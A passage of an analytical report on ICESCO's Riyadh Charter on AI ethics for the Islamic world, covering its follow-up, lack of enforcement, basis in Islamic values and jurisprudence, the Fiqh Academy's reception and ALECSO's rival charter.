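The committee's announced task is to monitor how AI develops and make recommendations. Despite its name, it would not be a regulator that inspects ministries or hears complaints. Spread evenly over 53 member states, the target of 25,000 training places would come to about 470 per country. That could be a real help to a small state, but it would be barely noticeable in Indonesia or Nigeria unless those trained went on to teach others. The announcement describes the training as technical, so it is unclear how much would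 cover the charter's ethics.

### What has followed

By late 2026, most of the visible follow-up consisted of agreements, calls and plans. Neither ICESCO nor SDAIA appears to have published the Monitoring Committee's membership or advice, or the number of young people trained under the 2024 pledge. Some of this work may be under way without publicity.

The December 2025 agreement between ICESCO and SDAIA is the most formal step. ICESCO reports that it provides for joint initiatives based on the charter's principles, better AI knowledge and skills in member states, and safe use of the technology. The announcement contains no budget, timetable or target. Zawya's *SDAIA, ICESCO to activate Riyadh Charter on AI across 53 member states* and MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Partner to Implement Riyadh Charter on AI* both present the agreement as reaching all of ICESCO's members, which is its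 aim, although each state would still have to act for itself.

The Islamic World AI Index could be more important. Leaders MENA reports that at the index's launch in Baku, SDAIA spokesperson Majid Al-Shehri said it would turn the charter's principles into measurable indicators, standards and roadmaps. It would assess how ready countries are for AI and how far they have adopted it. No list of indicators and no country scores seem to be public yet.

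The choice of indicators matters because a government can adopt AI without using it ethically. The ministry with the faulty grading tool, for example, would score well on adoption. To measure the governance principles, the index would need figures such as the share of government AI systems with an appeals procedure, or the average number of days it takes to correct a wrong decision. These figures are harder to collect than the number of AI strategies or data centres, and governments may not want to publish them.

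In January 2026, AlMalik asked education ministries to teach the charter's principles and called capacity building the key to reducing development gaps, according to Star Vision News. No ministry appears to have announced a curriculum based on the charter since then.

No member state appears to have cited the charter in a national law or policy. Oman came closest to promising to do so. At the drafting workshop in July 2024, Ali Al Shidhani, an undersecretary at Oman's technology ministry, said that the ministry would oversee the charter and was already updating its AI ethics policies. ICESCO's *Ethical Charter of AI in the Islamic World Workshop* records the remark but does not explain what overseeing the charter would involve. He spoke two months before the charter was finished, so his remark is at best a statement of intent.

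Saudi Arabia's risk framework has the same seven principles that ICESCO attributed to the charter in December 2025, but it is not clear that the framework is based on the charter. The principles appear to be older than the charter, so it is more likely that both documents draw on SDAIA's earlier work. Gowling WLG describes the framework's foundations as Islamic values, including justice, human dignity and doing no harm, and does not mention the charter.

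### The lack of enforcement

The charter has no legal force. The nursing student could quote it in a letter to the ministry, but a court would decide her case under national law. ICESCO cannot fine a ministry or order it to re-mark an essay.

There seems to be no detailed published criticism of the charter on this point. The closest is *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate*, an opinion piece for Arab News by Mona Hamdy, who teaches applied ethics at Harvard. Hamdy praises the charter as an "exportable global framework", but also wants the region to create enforceable standards and certify ethical systems. She does not offer this as a criticism, but the proposal would be unnecessary if the charter already did both.

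ICESCO would presumably answer that it set out to teach and raise awareness, not to police anyone. That answer has some merit, because non-binding norms, which lawyers call soft law, can appear while legislation is still years away. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, a post from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), argues that soft law has become central because AI has spread faster than states could write binding rules. A binding treaty among 53 states with very different legal systems would also have taken much longer than the charter, and might well have been weaker.

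This defence works for the conduct principles but not for redress and compensation. A course can make an engineer more competent and perhaps wiser, but compensating a pupil for a lost year takes a body with money and the authority to decide claims, and in most countries only the state can create one. ICESCO itself found that the laws of some member states do not adequately protect people against rapid changes in AI. It also considers it imperative that people in the Islamic world have as much protection as people elsewhere. Raising awareness may lead to better laws, but people in those countries are no better protected until it does.

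ICESCO also aimed to do more than teach. It criticised existing charters as too general and abstract, and wanted its own to give organisations tangible help in building ethical systems. By that standard, the charter's lack of procedures is a bigger problem than its lack of penalties. Gowling WLG describes SDAIA's risk framework as a flexible guide, not a rigid rulebook, but it still sets out steps an official could start using immediately. If the ministry put the chance of a serious marking error at 20% a year, it would rate the likelihood 3 out of 4. With an impact of 3, the risk would score 9, which counts as high. The ministry would then choose safeguards, give each one an owner and a deadline, and decide whether to approve the tool, restrict it or stop using it.

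ICESCO could add such procedures without asking any state for new powers. A model complaints form and a standard contract for buying AI would be a good start. If the ministry's contract had required the supplier to test the tool in every region and pay for re-marking, the ministry could have enforced those duties under ordinary contract law, even in a country with no AI law.

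## How the charter draws on Islamic values and culture

ICESCO gives three reasons why the Islamic world needed its own charter: existing charters present their principles as universal but ignore local cultures, they are too general because they have to suit every sector, and they don't separate public uses of AI from private ones. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a fair text for testing these complaints, since ICESCO took it as a model and it applies to all 194 UNESCO member states.

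The complaint about culture, taken literally, is wrong about UNESCO. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) lists cultural diversity, human rights and dignity among the foundations of UNESCO's Recommendation. The Recommendation also has a policy area on culture, which the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) summarizes as respecting cultural and linguistic diversity and building it into AI systems.

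The complaint is more convincing if it means that a general duty to respect local cultures does not settle what any one culture requires. Suppose Pakistan's schools want a chatbot to answer pupils' questions about religion. A duty to respect the pupils' beliefs would not settle whether the chatbot may give religious rulings, or which school of Islamic law it should follow where they differ. A charter for the Islamic world could address such questions, but ICESCO's summary of its own charter does not.

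ICESCO's complaint about generality is weaker. *The Gender Code* (2025) describes UNESCO's discussion of policy actions as expansive. For example, UNESCO asks states to encourage women's entrepreneurship, involve women at every stage of an AI system's life, and account for the environmental effects of AI systems and the data infrastructure behind them. These instructions are broad, but ICESCO's six recommendations are no more specific. The complaint probably fits shorter texts better, such as the Asilomar AI Principles.

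### Public and private uses

ICESCO may have a point about the public–private distinction. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* reports that the Recommendation bans AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Governments are the obvious target of these bans, so UNESCO did consider the dangers of public power, but the bans don't amount to separate guidelines for public and private uses.

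The distinction matters even within ICESCO's own fields. A bookshop's software may recommend whatever earns the most, and customers who dislike this can shop elsewhere. A national library has a duty to everyone who uses it, so its search engine should not hide a book because a publisher paid for a rival title to come first. Guidelines would be most useful for mixed cases, such as a private company that runs the library's search engine under contract.

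ICESCO seems to have dropped its promise of such guidelines, which are missing from its summary of the principles. Its conference paper lists what sets the charter apart twice. One list is in the future tense, repeats the July 2024 concept note almost word for word, and includes the promise. The other is in the present tense and has only the grounding in Islamic values and the focus on education, science and culture. The charter's full text might still draw the distinction, but it would be odd for ICESCO to omit one of its three reasons for writing the charter from its summary. If the full text doesn't draw the distinction, the charter has the same weakness ICESCO found in the others.

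### A question about knowledge

ICESCO responded to excessive generality by narrowing its question to when it is ethical to use AI to produce, transmit and share knowledge. Producing knowledge is mainly research, transmitting it is mainly teaching, and sharing it is the work of publishers, libraries and museums. The question suits an organisation that advises education ministers, and it could have led to detailed rules on matters such as AI-written textbooks or the translation of manuscripts.

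The finished charter appears to go beyond the question of how knowledge is produced and shared. According to ICESCO, the preamble discusses healthcare as well as education and cultural preservation, and the principle of redress covers any harm from AI. A patient injured by a surgical robot therefore has a claim to compensation, though that claim has nothing to do with producing or sharing knowledge. If the question were broadened to include such cases because every AI system processes information, it would no longer limit what the charter covers. ICESCO had criticised other organisations for writing charters that go beyond their expertise, and its own charter seems to do the same.

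### The values ICESCO names

Besides the charter's principles, such as dignity and solidarity, ICESCO names other values it associates with Islam or the Islamic world. The conference paper describes Islam as a religion of peace, tolerance and wisdom, and as a moral compass for the digital age. It says technology should leave Islamic identity intact, including "the central role of the family". The ICESCO concept note adds justice, compassion and the sanctity of life.

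None of the fifteen principles is about the family, and ICESCO does not explain what the family's central role would mean for AI. Suppose a 16-year-old tells her school's careers chatbot that she wants to study abroad against her parents' wishes. Respect for the family might be a reason to involve her parents, while her privacy and dignity are reasons to keep the conversation confidential. ICESCO does not explain how the school should weigh these reasons.

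The proposals on heritage and language are more concrete. ICESCO wants schools to use AI for interactive lessons on Islamic history, the achievements of Muslim scientists, and classical Arabic literature. It also mentions linguistic diversity, which matters because many people in its member states speak Urdu, Malay or Hausa rather than Arabic. The concept note includes a warning that AI could make cultures more alike. A ministry could respond by paying to digitise books in a language that current AI models handle badly.

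ICESCO also writes that AI continues the scientific traditions of Islamic culture. It gives no examples here, but Hamdy's Arab News article mentions the House of Wisdom in Baghdad and the observatories of Samarkand. This historical claim is a useful reply to anyone who thinks of AI as a foreign import, but it does not help anyone decide which uses of AI are right.

The conference paper appeals to Islamic values only in general terms. It cites no verse of the Qur'an, saying of the Prophet Muhammad or ruling by a jurist, and it does not mention the *maqasid al-shari'a*, the purposes that Islamic law is held to serve. The charter itself may contain citations that ICESCO left out of a summary for education ministers, but ICESCO has described it just as generally elsewhere. According to ICESCO (2025), Hammami told a conference in Doha in September 2025 that the charter placed human dignity, justice,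 equity and solidarity at its core.

A charter that argued from particular verses might have divided the 53 member states. Muslims have no supreme religious authority that could settle what the texts require, and scholars have reached contradictory answers on some questions of medical ethics, according to *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients*, a paper on Saudi hospitals. But because the charter stays general, readers cannot tell what Islam adds to an idea like fairness, or which value should prevail when two conflict.

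### Deriving principles from Islamic sources

Hamdy makes some of the connections that ICESCO leaves out. She lists the *maqasid* as preserving life, intellect, dignity, property, religion and lineage. She argues that the maxim of no harm and no harm in return creates a duty to prevent bias and protect vulnerable people, and that *shura*, or consultation, creates a duty to design AI inclusively. These arguments are hers, not the charter's. She goes directly from each principle to a duty, so someone could accept the maxim and still not know how much bias counts as harm.

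Jurists have a longer procedure for judging new technologies. *Islamic Perspectives on Polygenic Testing and Selection of IVF Embryos (PGT-P)*, a paper on choosing embryos by their genes, describes it. The *maqasid* are the goals, a set of maxims provides the tools, and the jurist weighs benefits against harms throughout. There are five main maxims:

- the intention behind an act matters in judging it
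- doubt does not override certainty
- hardship justifies leniency
- people must remove harm
- custom carries authority

In a hypothetical case, a museum wants to teach history by letting visitors talk to an AI version of Ibn Sina, the eleventh-century physician known in Europe as Avicenna. Teaching history is a lawful purpose. If jurists presume that new things are permissible, a vague worry about the technology is not enough to forbid the exhibit, because doubt does not override certainty.

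Two harms are more definite. A visitor might follow the character's medical advice, which endangers life, or mistake its invented opinions for Ibn Sina's own, which misleads the intellect. The museum therefore has to block medical advice and show which answers come from Ibn Sina's books. If visitors are used to actors playing historical figures, custom is a reason to think a clear notice is enough to tell them they are watching a performance. The maxim on hardship does not apply, since nobody needs the character. With those safeguards, the benefit to visitors probably outweighs the remaining harm, so the museum may go ahead. A jurist could dispute any of these steps.

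The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, an OIC council of jurists (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence), used similar reasoning in a May 2025 resolution on video games. The resolution, printed in the academy's *Academy News Issue N57* (2025), permits people to play video games by default, except those that harm religion, self, intellect, wealth or progeny, or that lead players to neglect their duties. It also allows companies to make and sell games free of these harms if they respect the creator's intellectual property.

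The games ruling is close to what a careful secular regulator might decide, apart from the protection of religion. At the same session, the Academy made a more distinctive ruling on donated breast milk. Under Islamic law, nursing creates a form of kinship, so two children fed by the same woman may not marry. The Academy decided that women who donate milk for premature babies may ask for their names to stay private, but companies that make medicines from donated milk must let the babies' families find out who the donors were. An AI system that managed such a company's records would have to keep the names retrievable. A programmer could not work this out from ICESCO's list of principles, and a general principle of privacy might favour deleting the names.

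Islamic sources could also support principles already in the charter. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which proposes an Islamic framework for dealing with AI-generated fakes, refers to the traditional view that moral responsibility lies with humans as God's deputies (vicegerents) on earth. If that is right, an official cannot hand responsibility to a machine, which is a religious argument for human control and accountability.

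*A scientometric study of Maqasid al-shariah research* reports that some critics consider the concept of *maqasid* too subjective, and that some accuse jurists of using it to justify government policies in the name of the public interest. For example, a government could block a chatbot that criticised it and claim to be protecting its citizens' intellect. ICESCO's general appeal to "Islamic values" is even easier to misuse, because it gives no reasoning for a critic to examine.

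### Can principles be Islamic and universal?

ICESCO aims for what it calls a "local universal": principles that start from the cultural, social and moral context of the Islamic world but make sense to all of humanity. It hopes that an Islamic approach to AI will also give non-Muslim countries ideas they can use.

One argument for this aim is that people can accept a principle without sharing the tradition it came from. Muslim scholars have long judged hadith, the reports of what the Prophet said and did, partly by whether each person in the chain of transmission was known and trustworthy. A similar rule for AI would require a chatbot to show where a claim came from and which sources it passed through. A librarian in Norway could adopt this rule without holding any view about Islam. Hadith scholarship would be a good foundation for ICESCO's principle of truth and authenticity, though ICESCO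 does not make the connection itself.

The principles that everybody accepts may be the ones to which Islam makes no difference. Dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity could also appear in a charter from a country such as Chile. Where Islamic sources do change the answer, other people may disagree with it. If a museum replaced an AI version of Ibn Sina with one of Moses, whom Muslims regard as a prophet, most Muslim jurists would object however clearly the museum labelled it. Curators in Paris might see no problem. People in the Islamic world don't always agree with each other either, since it includes Sunni and Shia Muslims and large Christian minorities.

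The local universal therefore seems achievable for rules about handling knowledge, where Islamic scholarship has developed detailed methods that also work for non-believers. It is much less plausible for rules about sacred subjects, which a charter could present as local. ICESCO's question about knowledge is thus a better starting point than it may first appear. But ICESCO would have to explain how the tradition leads to the rules, because without that reasoning only the preamble is Islamic, even if the principles are universal.

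### The reception at the Fiqh Academy

AlMalik presented the charter to Islamic jurists on 5 May 2025, at the same session of the Fiqh Academy, which met in Doha from 4 to 8 May. ICESCO (2025) reports that senior scholars praised the charter, and that there were calls to include it in the session's final recommendations and send it to all 57 OIC states. AlMalik was well placed to advocate for it, as he had been a member of the Academy since 2020, was the rapporteur of the session on AI, and chaired the committee that drafted its decisions.

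The International Islamic Fiqh Academy did not follow those calls in its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The preamble records that the Council had reviewed the Riyadh Charter, which it misdates to 2025. The charter is the only outside document named in the preamble, which shows that the Council paid attention to it. But reviewing the charter does not amount to endorsing it, and neither the rulings nor the recommendations mention it. The two recommendations are to study whether AI could have legal personality and to hold specialised symposiums.

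The ruling itself is that people may develop and use AI on six conditions:

- its purpose, use, funding and results must be lawful
- it must bring benefit and prevent harm
- it must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols
- it must protect information, rights and freedoms
- it must not threaten individual, social or national security
- its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented

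Several of the Academy's conditions resemble the charter's principles, especially those on harm and honesty, but these ideas are common enough that the Academy need not have taken them from ICESCO. The conditions on funding and religious symbols have no counterpart in ICESCO's summary. Because Islamic law forbids interest, a harmless AI tutor could presumably fail the funding condition if its makers had paid for it with an interest-bearing bank loan. The Academy, in turn, has no condition on human control, solidarity or compensation.

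Participants backed other documents on the closing day. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Council of the Academy Endorses OIC and MWL Declarations at 26th Session* (2025) lists two texts from the Mecca-based Muslim World League and an OIC declaration on women, but not the Riyadh Charter.

The abstract of the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* therefore overstates the charter's support by calling it "widely recognized and endorsed by Islamic scholars". Some scholars evidently praised it, but the Academy as a body only took note of it. According to the abstract, the session also highlighted the charter as a moral and strategic compass, but in ICESCO's report that comparison comes from AlMalik's own speech.

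### The Arab League's charter

A month later, the Arab League's organisation for education, culture and science (ALECSO) published its own AI ethics charter. ALECSO (2025) gives much the same reason for it as ICESCO, that global work on AI ethics may overlook particular cultures. Its survey of existing international texts covers UNESCO, the United Nations, the OECD, the European Union and the G20, but not the Riyadh Charter. Lack of awareness is unlikely to explain the omission, since one of ALECSO's experts represented SDAIA.

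ALECSO's charter has sixteen principles, each with guidelines for education, culture and scientific research. These guidelines are close to the practical detail that ICESCO found lacking elsewhere. Under them, for instance, researchers should not use generative AI to write peer-reviewed papers or dissertations, and no AI system alone should decide a person's educational path. ALECSO's charter also relies on international human rights law much more openly than the Riyadh Charter does.

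ALECSO's document is also more explicit about religion than ICESCO's Riyadh Charter. One principle requires people who develop, distribute or use AI to respect Arab heritage and Islamic beliefs, and not to violate what Islam holds sacred. Like ICESCO, ALECSO does not derive this from scripture or jurisprudence, but its rule is specific enough that someone could break it. It also bars AI in schools from exposing pupils to religious or cultural values that conflict with Islamic beliefs. Read strictly, this could prevent a Christian pupil in Egypt from using an AI tutor to study her own religion, although ALECSO also promises equal access to AI regardless of religion. ICESCO's vaguer wording avoids that conflict, but it gives schools less guidance on what their software may teach.
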